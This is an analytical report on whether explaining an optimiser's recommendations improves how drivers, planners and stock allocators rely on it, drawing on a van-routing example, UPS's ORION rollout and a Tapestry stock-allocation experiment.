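# Explaining an optimiser's recommendations: adoption, correction and blind compliance among planners and drivers

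## What an optimiser recommends and what a reason for it could be

An optimiser is software that searches for the best-scoring plan its rules allow. Companies use optimisers to put a van's stops in order, divide customers among vehicles, draw up timetables and decide how much stock each shop receives. The recommended plan goes to an operator, meaning a driver, planner, stock allocator or packer who can choose whether to act on it. Usually the operator gets only the plan. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) notes that a plan conveys how to reach a goal but leaves out the reasons for the choices in it.

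Researchers who design optimisation methods often treat this omission as harmful. *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models* (2022) warns that users who cannot get their questions answered lose trust, which leads to weak adoption. *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (2024) gives a similar warning. Both papers use this concern to motivate a new method, but direct tests of it are rare. Liu, Marriott and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, found virtually no empirical research on whether users trust optimisers, let alone on how explanations affect that trust.

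### A van, a house and a clinic

A van leaves its depot at eight with two parcels, one for a house 3 km along the road and one for a clinic 9 km along the same road. The van takes two minutes per kilometre and ten minutes per delivery. The clinic accepts parcels before 8:25 or after noon. The van must be back at the depot by ten, to load for a round on the other side of town. The resident of the house would like the parcel by 8:30.

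The objective is the quantity the optimiser minimises or maximises, in this case kilometres driven. A constraint is a condition on the plan. The clinic's hours and the ten o'clock return are hard constraints, which every plan must meet. The resident's wish is a soft constraint, which a plan may break with a penalty. The company has set that penalty at one extra kilometre for every ten minutes of delay.

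The best plan sends the van past the house to the clinic first. The van reaches the clinic at 8:18, leaves at 8:28, delivers to the house at 8:40 and returns before nine, having driven 18 km. A penalty of one kilometre brings the score to 19. If the driver stops at the house first, the van reaches the clinic at 8:28, three minutes too late. It then has to make a second trip after noon, which brings the total distance to 24 km.

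The better plan looks foolish to the driver because it passes a customer who wants the parcel early, even though the van is already on that road and stopping would add no distance. The drawback of stopping only appears 6 km further on. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, give a similar real case from an electricity network. The planning software reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, for no visible reason. It did so then because the evening peak would leave the network too loaded to reconfigure. Users may also distrust a route for a simpler reason. *A Conceptual Framework for Establishing Trust in Real World Intelligent Systems* (2021) notes that they may expect two customers who live side by side to be consecutive stops, but a sound plan can separate them.

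Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025), in *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, write the general form of such a problem as minimising f(x; θ) over all x in X(θ). In the van's case, x is the order of stops, f is the score, θ is the data (distances, opening hours, unloading times) and X(θ) is the set of plans that meet the hard constraints. A recommendation can therefore go wrong in the search for x, in the data θ, or in the choice of f.

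Search is hard because the number of possible plans grows so quickly. Two stops have two possible orders, and twenty stops have about 2.4 billion billion. Otto and colleagues explain that exact methods often cannot solve large problems of this type in reasonable time, so practitioners use heuristics, search methods that find good plans quickly without proving them the best. "Always drive to the nearest customer left" is a heuristic, but it works badly here because it stops at the house first and scores 24. When a step looks strange to a driver at UPS, whose software puts a whole day of stops in order, it may pay off later or it may be a flaw in the plan, and the driver cannot tell which from the van.

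Small errors in the data can also lead to a wrong recommendation. Suppose the resident always waits at the gate, so the delivery takes six minutes instead of ten. The van can then stop at the house first, leave at 8:12 and reach the clinic at 8:24. That plan covers 18 km with no penalty, which beats the recommended plan. If the driver knows about the resident's habit and the software has no record of it, the driver has private information, meaning something the operator knows that is missing from the optimiser's data. A driver who uses it and stops at the house first makes an override, a departure from the recommendation, and is right to do so. On a morning when the resident is slow to the door, the same override leaves the company 6 km worse off.

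### Five kinds of reason

In this report, an oracle is a system that gives answers but can't be questioned. Routing software is an oracle if the driver can only follow or ignore its list of stops, even if a reason is printed beside each one. The alternative is interrogation, in which the operator asks the system questions or proposes changes and sees how its answer changes. There are at least five kinds of reasons, and some would be useless to a driver at a stop.

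One kind of explanation describes how the method works, for example "the software compares possible orders of stops and keeps the one with the lowest score". This is equally true of every route the software produces, so it cannot help anyone judge a particular one. Fox and colleagues reject a retelling of the algorithm's steps as an explanation, and *A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization* (2023) also rejects handing over the bare model or pointing to a proof that the algorithm is correct. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, treat such accounts as mainly for the people who build and debug the algorithm. But these accounts may also be useful to operators where adoption is the goal, because an operator who learns that the method is a serious one could reasonably follow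 it more often, even without understanding any single plan better.

A trace of the search shows the plans the software found along the way and their scores, such as 24 and then 19. Liu, Marriott and colleagues built such a display for routes and regard it as a form of transparency because it shows part of how the software works. The trace shows that the search made progress, but not how close the final plan is to the best one, since a search that stops far short of the best plan also leaves a trace of steady improvement.

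A statement of the objective and its trade-offs would tell the driver that the score counts kilometres and adds one for every ten minutes the resident waits beyond 8:30. Like an account of the method, this statement is the same every morning, but an operator can disagree with it. If the firm valued the resident's time at one kilometre per minute of delay, driving past would score 28, stopping first would still score 24, and the optimiser would recommend stopping first. Fox and colleagues make the general point with time and money. One plan may take longer but cost less than another, and which is better depends on the relative value of time and money.

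A contrastive explanation answers "why this plan and not that one?" by giving how much worse the alternative would be or which constraint it would break. For the van, stopping at the house first would mean missing the clinic's morning hours and driving 6 km more. There is some evidence that people want this kind of explanation. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants videos of three planning problems and collected 168 questions about the plans. Of these, 157 began with "why", and about nine in ten asked, openly or by implication, why the plan did one thing and not another. The sample is small, but the pattern is strong enough to take seriously. According to *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018), the explanation only needs to show that the plan is no worse than the one the user would have chosen. Existing methods compute such answers for routes and for planners'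 "why not" questions, and *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) proposes one for a broad class of optimisation problems.

Finally, a designer can state what data the system has and lacks, such as "the plan allows ten minutes at every house; there is no information on who is at home". This tells the driver where knowledge the system lacks would matter, but doesn't argue for the plan. Such statements are needed because a mathematical model necessarily simplifies the real problem, as Liu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) stress in *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop*. Chakraborti and colleagues trace the need for explanation to two differences between the user and the planning system: the user has far less computing power and judges the plan against a different picture of the problem. A contrastive explanation mostly addresses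 the first difference, and a statement of the data mostly addresses the second.

### Three claims and what each needs

The case for giving operators reasons contains three claims, and evidence for one of them can be evidence against another.

One claim is that giving operators reasons increases adoption, which is the share of recommendations, right or wrong, that they follow. This requires that operators reject recommendations because they cannot see the point of them, and not because the plan makes their day harder or lowers their pay. They must also have time to read the reason, and must understand it, find it convincing and be free to act on it. All these conditions can be met even when the recommendation is bad.

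According to the claim about correction, reasons let operators fix faults in a system's objective or constraints. For this to happen, there must actually be a fault, such as a penalty that undervalues the resident's time. The reason must reveal that fault, which an account of the method or a trace of the search would rarely do. The operator must also know better than the people who set the objective, and the operator's objection must be able to change future plans. Otherwise, a driver could override the same stop every morning without changing the objective.

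The remaining claim is that reasons reduce blind compliance, which means following recommendations, including wrong ones, without checking them. The requirements are stricter for this claim than for the others. The reason has to look different when the recommendation is wrong, the operator must have some knowledge to check it against, and the check must be worth the effort to a driver who still has a full load of parcels to deliver.

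The first of those conditions fails easily, because the software usually computes the reason from the same data as the recommendation. Suppose again that the resident waits at the gate. A contrastive explanation that used the ten-minute figure would still give 8:28 as the van's arrival time at the clinic. Both that time and the plan it supports would be wrong, and the driver could catch the mistake only if the explanation showed the ten-minute figure.

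Two experiments with simpler decisions suggest that the worry is real. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports preliminary findings from a pilot study in which 121 lay participants approved or refused loans with the help of a model's recommendations. One group also saw the financial outcome that the same model predicted for each option, which comes close to a contrastive explanation. That group tended to follow the recommendations more, especially the incorrect ones.

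Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran a larger, pre-registered experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices. The system merged an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Its advice was right 75% of the time whether the two agreed or not, but participants followed it more when they could see that the two agreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. This counts as a success on the adoption claim but is a bad result for the claim about blind compliance. Neither experiment involved an optimiser's plan, so they show what can happen, not what drivers do.

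### Why adoption is a poor measure

Suppose an optimiser makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound. An operator decides rightly by following a sound recommendation or overriding an unsound one. (This is generous to overrides, since a driver can replace a bad plan with a worse one.)

| Operator | Sound ones followed, of 80 | Unsound ones followed, of 20 | Adoption | Right decisions | Most right decisions possible at that adoption |
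|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 15 | 75 | 65 | 95 |
| B | 76 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 85 |
| C | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 | 100 |

B has the highest adoption, and C's is barely higher than A's. Yet C makes 15 more right decisions than B and 27 more than A. C comes closest to calibrated reliance, which means following recommendations when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong. Most of the literature calls this appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines the two ways to fall short of it as over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

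Counting right decisions is better but can still mislead. A follows three quarters of both the sound and the unsound recommendations, and B follows 95% of each, so neither can tell the two kinds apart. If an explanation turned A into B, the company would gain 12 right decisions and might wrongly conclude that its staff now understood the plans. Both A and B do worse than a person who blindly follows every recommendation and gets 80 right.

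The last column of the table shows that adoption is only loosely related to good decisions. An operator who follows 80 recommendations could get anywhere from 60 to 100 decisions right, depending on which 80 they are. Jakubik and colleagues derive a similar range for a system that is right two thirds of the time. People who follow it two thirds of the time can get between 33.3% and 100% of their decisions right.

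Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use this to divide an operator's losses into two parts. One part comes from following too many or too few recommendations, the other from following the wrong ones. If the operators know enough in principle to sort all 100 cases correctly, A falls 35 short of a perfect score, 5 because of the number followed and 30 because of the selection. B falls 23 short, 15 because of following too many and 8 because of the selection. If B also followed the remaining five recommendations, right decisions would rise only from 77 to 80, and the whole shortfall of 20 would come from following too many. C falls 8 short, all because of the selection.

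To separate these effects, a study needs to establish what the operator would have done without the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) does this by recording a first decision before the advice appears. Its "agreement fraction" measures adoption. Two further measures cover only cases where the person and the system initially disagree: how often people switch to the system's answer when it is right and they were wrong, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it is wrong. If A, B and C had initially disagreed with all 100 recommendations, they would score 75%, 95% and 95% on the first measure and 25%, 5% and 80% on the second. The use of such measures is fairly new. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, but 20 of them studied novices, so it remains unclear how experienced drivers or planners would behave.

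### Judging a plan

All of this assumes that someone can tell which recommendations were sound. Waiting often shows whether a prediction was right, as when the next day's weather confirms or refutes a forecast of rain. But after a van drives an 18 km route, the company knows only the length of that route, not how long the alternatives would have been. Jakubik and colleagues describe this as a general obstacle for software that recommends actions, because in real use one sees only the outcome of the chosen option. A driver can therefore follow poor routes for years without anything happening to show that they are poor.

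Liu, Marriott and colleagues point out that a user who knows the trade may find it hard to tell whether a plan is the best one possible, but can readily tell which of two plans is better, at least if the objective is well defined. For example, a driver can see that 18 km is shorter than 24 km without being able to verify that no shorter route exists for a full day of stops. Contrastive explanations and interrogation both use this ability by putting a second plan next to the first. However, the comparison depends on the data and the objective. If an unloading time or a penalty is wrong, the plan with the better score can be the worse one to drive.

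Company records show whether drivers followed the route, but seldom whether they should have. To measure blind compliance, researchers have to know in advance which recommendations are wrong, so they tend to build errors into their studies. Jakubik and colleagues, for instance, chose twelve loan applications so that the recommendation was wrong in four.

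## UPS's ORION: demonstrations, local settings and few reasons

Since the mid-2010s, the parcel carrier UPS has used software called ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation) to give most of its US drivers a computed order of stops. The routes often look foolish to drivers. Jack Levis, the UPS director who championed ORION, told Chiappinelli in *Buzzwords, Hidden Dimensions, and Innovation* that it may send a driver straight past three deliveries, and that drivers hate this. UPS nevertheless brought ORION into daily use across the country while telling drivers little about the reasons for a particular route.

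The fullest account is *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017). All five authors worked for UPS, and the project had just won the Franz Edelman Award, a leading prize for applied optimisation. They write frankly about what failed in the software but do not discuss how UPS disciplined drivers.

### Cheap routes that drivers could not use

Before ORION, UPS engineers planned routes by street rather than by individual delivery. An engineer arranged all the streets of a small area into one continuous path, the base route, which stayed in use for two years or more. It reached businesses early in the day and avoided congested roads. Three to five vans each covered part of it, and loaders arranged the parcels on the vans' shelves in route order. The base route assumed a stop on every street and ignored delivery deadlines, so UPS taught drivers to follow it roughly and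 adjust it using their own judgement.

ORION was meant to take over those adjustments. Planners would still decide which van carried which parcel, and the software would then find the cheapest order in which the driver could serve every customer within the promised times. It had to be fast, because the final list of addresses exists only when the van is full, and the driver leaves immediately afterwards. UPS estimated that one idle minute per driver per day would cost $15 million a year. Exact methods took too long, so the team built a heuristic.

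To test ORION, the team loaded the stops of a real route into a tablet and drove the recommended order in a car, pretending to make each delivery. If traffic made it impossible to reach a later stop on time, the tablet computed a new order. After several months and many improvements, the team concluded that UPS drivers could not use the routes. UPS halted the tests and gave the project 12 months to prove the idea or shut down.

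Holland and colleagues group the faults under software, data, and existing methods and metrics. The software produced a different pattern every day and took no account of how loaders had filled the van, so drivers would have spent longer looking for parcels. It also scheduled deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when the driver was due to collect parcels there anyway, although those customers expected their deliveries early. The map data put some customers in the wrong place and gave wrong distances and travel times.

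The paper is vague about the third group, saying only that some long-standing practices and measures worked against the project's aims. Jeff Winters, who co-wrote the paper, gives an example of what he calls a "dumb rule" in Nautilus' *Unhappy Truckers and Other Algorithmic Problems* (2013). UPS had penalised drivers for "breaking trace", or departing from the set route, even when doing so would have saved a second trip to the same area.

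The software's developers could not tell from a bad route which of these faults had caused it. Levis told Zicari (2017), in *Big Data at UPS. Interview with Jack Levis*, that when the software gave bad answers they examined the algorithm, and the fault turned out to be in the maps. A driver with only a printed reason, computed from the same faulty map, would have been even less able to find the fault.

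### Putting the usual route into the score

UPS had been delivering parcels for about a century but had few written rules for what made a route good. The optimisation specialists treated routing as a mathematical problem, the industrial engineers judged the results by existing UPS methods, and the two sides argued until progress stopped. Everyone agreed that routes should be consistent from day to day, but nobody could define this precisely. The team then built routes by hand, and at first spent months on several days' deliveries for a single route. This work led to the idea of including the base route in the optimiser's score.

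The team worked out where each customer had usually come in the delivery sequence. A customer might come third one day and tenth another, depending on how many stops there were on earlier streets, which gives a usual range of third to tenth. UPS made this range a soft constraint, so ORION can move a customer outside it, but with a penalty. Taking a range from past deliveries is much simpler than learning a whole objective from recorded routes.

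In simplified notation, the revised objective is to minimise

total cost = Σ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ + Σ (wWₖ + λₖLₖ + αₖAₖ + βₖBₖ).

The first sum adds up travel over pairs of stops. xᵢⱼ is 1 if the van goes directly from stop i to stop j, and 0 otherwise, and cᵢⱼ is the cost of serving i and driving to j, including the driver's time. The second sum runs over the stops. Wₖ is the time the driver waits before stop k can receive its delivery, and Lₖ is how late the delivery is. If the customer usually comes between places fₖ and gₖ in the sequence, and today's route serves them at place pₖ, then Aₖ = max(0, fₖ − pₖ) is how many places too early they come, and Bₖ = max(0, pₖ − gₖ) is how many places too late. w, λₖ, αₖ and βₖ are the costs per unit of Wₖ, Lₖ, Aₖ and Bₖ, respectively.

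Suppose a van serves a shop and two houses, A and B. The depot is 6 km from the shop, 5 km from A and 4 km from B. The shop is 3 km from each house, and the houses are 4 km apart. The driver has always visited the shop first and the houses second or third. Each position that a stop is moved outside its usual range adds a penalty equal to 2 km of driving, and no order causes waiting or lateness.

| Order of stops | Distance (km) | Places outside usual range | Score |
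|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, A, B | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Shop, B, A | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| A, shop, B | 15 | 2 | 19 |
| B, shop, A | 15 | 2 | 19 |
| B, A, shop | 17 | 3 | 23 |
| A, B, shop | 18 | 3 | 24 |

If only distance counts, two routes tie for shortest, and both put the shop second. The van might therefore start at A one morning and at B the next. This irregularity made the first version so hard to use. With the penalty, the shop comes first and one route is clearly best, but the van drives 2 km more. If the penalty were only half a kilometre per place, the two 15 km routes would score 16 and the shop would go back to second. The size of the penalty therefore sets how much extra driving UPS will accept for a regular route.

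The team handled safety similarly. Left turns and zigzagging across a busy street raise the risk of accidents, so the team increased the cost of travelling between two customers when the trip involved either.

This is a clear case of people correcting an optimiser's objective, and it supports part of the claim about correction. The objective had a fault, some of the people had knowledge of the trade that the model lacked, and they had the power to change the score. But the software gave them no reasons. They found the fault by driving the routes, building alternatives by hand and comparing them with the software's routes. *Looking Under the Hood* (2016), a case study for which the sustainability organisation BSR interviewed UPS staff, reports that site managers and drivers were on the development team from the start. They were helping to design the system, which a driver who receives a finished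 route in the morning cannot do.

The new penalty also made ORION easier to accept, because it kept routes closer to those drivers already knew, and familiar routes need less explaining. Holland and colleagues list it among their techniques for managing change for that familiarity. If drivers followed the second version more readily, it may have been because the routes were better or because they were more familiar. Counting the routes drivers followed would not show which.

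### Rides, a game and a help key

Few people at UPS believed that software could improve on the drivers, and the team answered the doubters mostly with demonstrations. In October 2007 it took the vice president of industrial engineering on a simulated delivery run. Halfway through, he stopped the ride and asked whether UPS had spent years telling its drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it. The authors regard this remark as a turning point.

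The team built a routing game for managers. A player received a set of customers with time windows and chose whom to serve first. The computer then arranged the remaining stops and reported the total cost. A player who thought another choice would be better could undo the move and try it. This is a simple form of interrogation, and the difference in cost between two choices is most of what a contrastive explanation would contain. UPS showed the game to managers at all levels of the company. The paper does not mention drivers playing it.

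Before UPS required drivers to follow ORION's routes, each had to take two simulated rides in their own van, with the software directing them round a real route. BSR reports that such rides helped employees see how passing a house and returning later could save effort overall.

A ride of this kind shows that ORION did well on one route. Like an account of the method, it could increase adoption without explaining tomorrow's route, and a driver convinced by two good routes is no better able to recognise a bad third one. A persuasive demonstration could even increase blind compliance, because drivers may come to trust bad routes as well as good ones.

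The team also changed how it presented the numbers. In *Of Math and Men*, a Fast Company interview reposted by JL (2013), Levis admits that early on his team just told drivers each morning how many miles the computer had planned. A driver used to 155 miles might learn that 140 was enough, which sounded like a criticism. The team then put up a sheet that read "Beat the computer". Levis recalls a driver who normally covered 150 miles, received a target of 140, came back having driven 135 and declared the system no good. Levis believes ORION caused the improvement and that the driver never recognised it. The driver may also have known something ORION did not account for, but on either reading nobody explained the route to him.

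In July 2016, a reporter rode along on a demonstration for Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*. The tablets in the van showed package information, expected arrival times and a map of upcoming stops. UPS route planners had these functions, but drivers on the road at the time saw only the sequence of stops, without reasons for it. At kiosks in UPS buildings, drivers could preview their route on a map and learn how the algorithm generally reached its decisions.

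UPS deliberately hid ORION's mathematics. Holland and colleagues advise other companies to hide complexity so that it does not intimidate users, and Levis told Zicari that operations staff "do not know they are using such advanced mathematics". Some secondary accounts suggest otherwise. For example, a student post on a Harvard website states that UPS adjusted the system to explain some of its suggestions. The post lists the BSR study among its references, and BSR does report that UPS took care, especially at first, to make every aspect of ORION easy for drivers to understand. This suggests training and simpler routes. None of the accounts based on direct contact with UPS describes software that gave a driver the reason for a stop.

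BSR adds that once drivers had learned to trust ORION, the team introduced more efficient routes that were even less intuitive. This makes commercial sense, but it meant that drivers relied more on trust as the plans became harder for them to check.

Planners had more information and control. They could set a time buffer so that ORION aimed to deliver well before the deadline on a congested route. They could also narrow the usual ranges before Christmas, when a full van makes it hard to reach parcels out of order. ORION recomputed every van's route once a minute during loading, and planners could watch the results. Over time they learned how the base route affected ORION's results and began to edit base routes, which produced further savings. This is the case's best evidence that letting people see how an optimiser responds helps them correct it, but it concerns planners, and the paper does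 not separate these savings from the rest.

Users could get a reason for a specific result in only one way, by pressing a key that sent the data and a question to the optimisation specialists, who analysed the route with special programs and replied. The specialists also used these questions to improve the algorithm and find errors in the data. So UPS recognised that people sometimes needed to know why, and it had specialists tell them. The paper does not report how many questions came in, how many came from drivers or how long the answers took, but a driver in the middle of a delivery could hardly have waited for one.

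### Persuaded or made to comply

The number of drivers using ORION rose from 21 in 2008 to 268 in 2011, 7,150 in 2013 and 55,000 in 2016. By the end, 700 people worked full time on deployment. They spent an average of six days preparing each route, including map corrections and training. A team could leave a package centre, the local depot where drivers start, only after the centre had maintained a set level of improvement for at least two weeks.

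According to BSR, performance at early sites dropped significantly once the deployment team left. BSR attributes this to managers who still compared each driver with their own past results, and describes the remedy as new measures, including the percentage of time a driver followed the ORION route. Levis similarly told Chiappinelli that drivers would humour the visiting team and then carry on as before, so UPS began to measure them on things they controlled: whether they maintained their map, overrode the system and followed its solution.

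This counts against the idea that demonstrations alone persuaded drivers, because persuaded drivers should have kept following the routes after the trainers left. The teams also corrected data and solved problems on the spot, and that help may have declined when they left, which could also explain the change. But UPS itself concluded that it needed to measure compliance.

Some drivers saw this measurement as a threat. *Meet ORION* (2014), an article by Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), reports that UPS wanted drivers to follow the trace 85% of the time, and that managers called in and harassed those who fell short or drove more miles than ORION had projected. TDU is a reform group within the drivers' union, the Teamsters, and the article attacks the union's leaders as well as UPS, so it is hardly neutral. It also dates from early in the rollout. Still, its basic point about measurement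 agrees with what BSR and Levis describe from the company's side.

UPS's own account was gentler. Transport Topics reports that the company encouraged drivers to use their judgement when they saw a way to improve the route, for instance by making an extra stop when ahead of schedule. In the same article, Levis said that technology and a human together do better than either alone. Both accounts can be true, because a target of 85% leaves some room for judgement. But good and bad overrides count equally against the target, so a driver close to the limit has a reason to follow a stop order he knows is wrong.

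TDU gives examples of such orders. ORION instructed drivers to deliver on both sides of a divided road that they could not cross, and sent them the wrong way down a one-way street. It also failed to account for drivers on many routes having to unload bulky items early so that they can move inside the van. This last example involves practical private information held by the driver. TDU advised drivers to refer senseless instructions to management, then "work as directed" and record who gave the order. A driver who takes this advice has checked the recommendation, found it wrong and followed it anyway. This looks the same as blind compliance in the adoption figures, but a better explanation would not prevent it, because the driver already understands the problem.

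The threat of dismissal also mattered at UPS. Nautilus reported in 2013 that the latest contract barred UPS from dismissing a driver solely on information from GPS or a successor system. TDU's *Technology & Discipline* describes an exception for "dishonesty", and claims that UPS alleged dishonesty in the vast majority of dismissals based on technology. The protections seem to have grown since. Teamsters Local 396's *UPS Contract Full Time Highlights* describes a new ban on any discipline based solely on technology. The Teamsters' *UPS National Master Tentative Agreement* (2023) lists an increase in the possible penalty for harassment by UPS, from three days' pay to five. These terms cover monitoring in general, so they do not show how often ORION led to discipline.

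According to the Harvard post, UPS requires drivers who depart from the route to explain why, and uses the answer to refine the algorithm if the driver's way was faster. Neither Holland and colleagues nor Levis, in his interviews with Chiappinelli and Zicari, mentions such a requirement. These first-hand accounts describe narrower channels, namely the help key and corrections to the map. Levis told Zicari that a driver could have a new route 30 seconds after someone edited the map to show a closed bridge. Staff could therefore correct the data, while planners and specialists controlled the penalties in the objective.

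### Large savings and no comparison group

UPS put the cost of developing and deploying ORION at $295 million, although INFORMS's *‘ORION’ delivers success for UPS* (2016) gives an investment of $250 million. By December 2015 the company had counted $320 million in cumulative savings. At full deployment it expected to save 100 million miles and between $300 million and $400 million a year. That mileage is about 7 miles per driver per day for 55,000 drivers working 250 days a year, which agrees with the six to eight that BSR reports. All these figures come from UPS, so the agreement shows only that they are consistent. The finance unit that verified the savings was outside the project but still part of UPS.

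Even if the savings are as large as UPS claims, they cannot be credited to the way it won drivers over, because centres that received ORION also received corrected maps, updated work measurements, revised base routes, training and new performance measures. Planners could then predict workloads better and divide parcels among vans more sensibly. In York, Pennsylvania, the first centre to use ORION for all its routes, results improved only after the team had corrected the data, simulated routes and trained the staff, all at about the same time.

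UPS rolled out ORION centre by centre over eight years, so it could have given drivers at some centres the simulated rides and drivers at others a short reason beside each surprising stop, then compared the results. Holland and colleagues report no such comparison, nor any group that received ORION without the demonstrations. The case therefore shows that a company can achieve very wide use of an optimiser while giving drivers few reasons, but not whether reasons would have led drivers to accept it sooner or with less resentment.

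The case offers even less evidence on whether drivers followed the right recommendations. The authors admit that ORION misses things a person would easily notice, that some drivers do better than the software, and that a small percentage of drivers and managers still dislike it. They report that ORION's adjustments to the base route are better on average than the drivers', but an average is not much help to a driver deciding about one stop. The published accounts do not report how many overrides improved the route, so they give no measure of calibrated reliance.

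Most of this evidence dates from 2013 to 2017, when the order of stops stayed fixed once the van had left, so it may not describe how drivers use ORION in 2026. Business Review reports that UPS added turn-by-turn directions in 2019. UPS later announced that ORION, by then used on more than 66,000 routes, would recalculate them during the day as traffic and pickups changed. A driver may now find that the order has changed since the morning and wonder why. Elsewhere in the industry, FreightWaves' *How HERE boosts AI route optimization with a reasoning layer* describes a prototype from the mapping company HERE Technologies that would explain, for example, why two trucks are going down the same street on the same day. HERE intends those explanations for dispatchers, not drivers.

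## Tapestry: stock allocators and the model they could not interpret

UPS never compared drivers who knew the reasons for a route with drivers who did not. An experiment at Tapestry, the fashion group behind Coach and Kate Spade, comes closer. Tapestry's allocators decide which products each shop receives and how many. They accepted less advice from a model they could understand than from one they could not, and their results were worse with the model they understood.

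*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment. It was still a working paper in June 2026, according to Kellogg's publication list at MIT Sloan. The result went against what earlier research had led the team to expect. It has since become a popular argument for not showing staff how a model works, which is a broader conclusion than the experiment supports.

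### When people turn away from algorithms

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm that forecasts better. The paper found that the tendency was especially strong after people had watched the algorithm perform, even if they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Later writers use the term more loosely. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* applies it to any reluctance, conscious or not, to accept an algorithm's recommendations.

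The tendency is not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and point out that the public readily relies on search engines, spell-checkers and film recommendations. Both findings may hold, since many people who trust an algorithm at first could lose that trust once they see it fail. Allocators are likely to see such failures because they work with the same model week after week and see sales figures after every decision.

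It is hard to predict how an explanation would affect an allocator in that position. The explanation might show that a bad recommendation had an ordinary cause, such as a week of unusual weather, and so protect the model's reputation. Or it might give the allocator a specific reason to expect the same failure again.

### Two models for one decision

Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for MIT Sloan, describes the two models. The interpretable one was a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales. If a shop sold s₁ of an item last week, s₂ the week before and s₃ the week before that, an average of this kind is

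w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to one. The other model used machine learning, which finds patterns in past data instead of applying a rule that somebody wrote down. It took in 16 weeks of data, along with information such as sales promotions and holidays.

Allocators made half of their decisions with advice from the moving average and half with advice from the machine-learning model. Both models' recommendations often conflicted with the allocators' first judgement, but the allocators accepted more of the machine-learning model's advice. According to Brown, when they overruled the moving average in situations where the two models performed about equally well, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less revenue. Brown gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so readers cannot tell from her account how much an interpretable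 model might cost a retailer.

DeStefano and colleagues limit the finding to cases of high perceived uncertainty, when allocators felt unsure what would sell. Such uncertainty is common in fashion retail but probably less common in delivery driving, since a driver who has worked the same streets for years may feel quite sure how long each stop takes.

Neither model came with written reasons for its recommendations. The interpretable model was one whose method an allocator could understand, and for a three-week average the method explains almost everything. An allocator who knows the weights and the sales can reproduce the recommended number and work out how different sales last week would have changed it. A driver who learns how ORION searches for routes can do neither. The experiment therefore tests a more complete kind of transparency than most optimisers could offer, and it does not test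 contrastive explanations.

### Overconfident troubleshooting

To find out why allocators preferred the model they could not interpret, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two of the algorithm's developers. From these interviews they developed the idea of overconfident troubleshooting, in which a person rejects an interpretable model's advice because they believe they understand a complex process better than they do. Brown adds that allocators often made up stories linking the model's inputs to its output, then overruled the model based on those stories.

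For example, suppose a shop sold 12 of a handbag last week, 6 the week before and 5 the week before that, and the model weights those weeks 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average is 8.8, so the model recommends sending nine. The allocator sees that the 12 is raising the average, decides that a coach party must have come through town, and leaves that week out. The weighted average of the other two weeks, with their weights scaled up to add to one, is 5.6, so the allocator sends six.

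If the bag is becoming popular and 12 customers want one next week, the shop runs out and loses six sales. With nine bags it would have lost three. If there was a coach party and demand falls back to six, the override was right and leaves the shop with three fewer unsold bags. The allocator's reasoning is the same in both cases, and it is sound only if the allocator knows about the coach party and has not invented it to explain the 12.

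The allocator may not learn of the mistake from sales either. In the bad case, the shop sells exactly the six bags the allocator expected. The empty shelf shows that at least six people wanted the bag, but not that 12 did. A theoretical paper by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) examines a related problem in high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis. According to the summary in Management Science's *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, their model shows how decision makers can stay permanently unsure how good a machine is.

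The machine-learning model gives the allocator a number without showing any figures behind it that the allocator could dispute. An allocator who thinks the number is too high can still overrule it, but only on a hunch. This may be why allocators changed the model's recommendations less often, though they did not necessarily agree with the ones they left unchanged.

If overconfidence is the problem, one alternative to hiding the model is to show people how good their own judgement has been. Dargnies and colleagues (2024) tried this for hiring decisions in an online experiment with 744 workers and 754 managers. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* reports that feedback on the managers' own hiring performance raised the share who delegated to an algorithm from 34% to 50%. A retailer could likewise show allocators how their past overrides had turned out, but it would first need to estimate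 the sales lost to each empty shelf.

### Respected colleagues and social proof

The interviews also suggested why allocators accepted advice they could not check. They knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm", after social proof, the habit of taking guidance from other people's behaviour when a situation is unclear. Allocators who were unsure what would sell could rely on the opinion of people with the same experience.

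UPS had used much the same combination with ORION, but it also measured compliance, so its adoption figures do not show the effect of involving colleagues.

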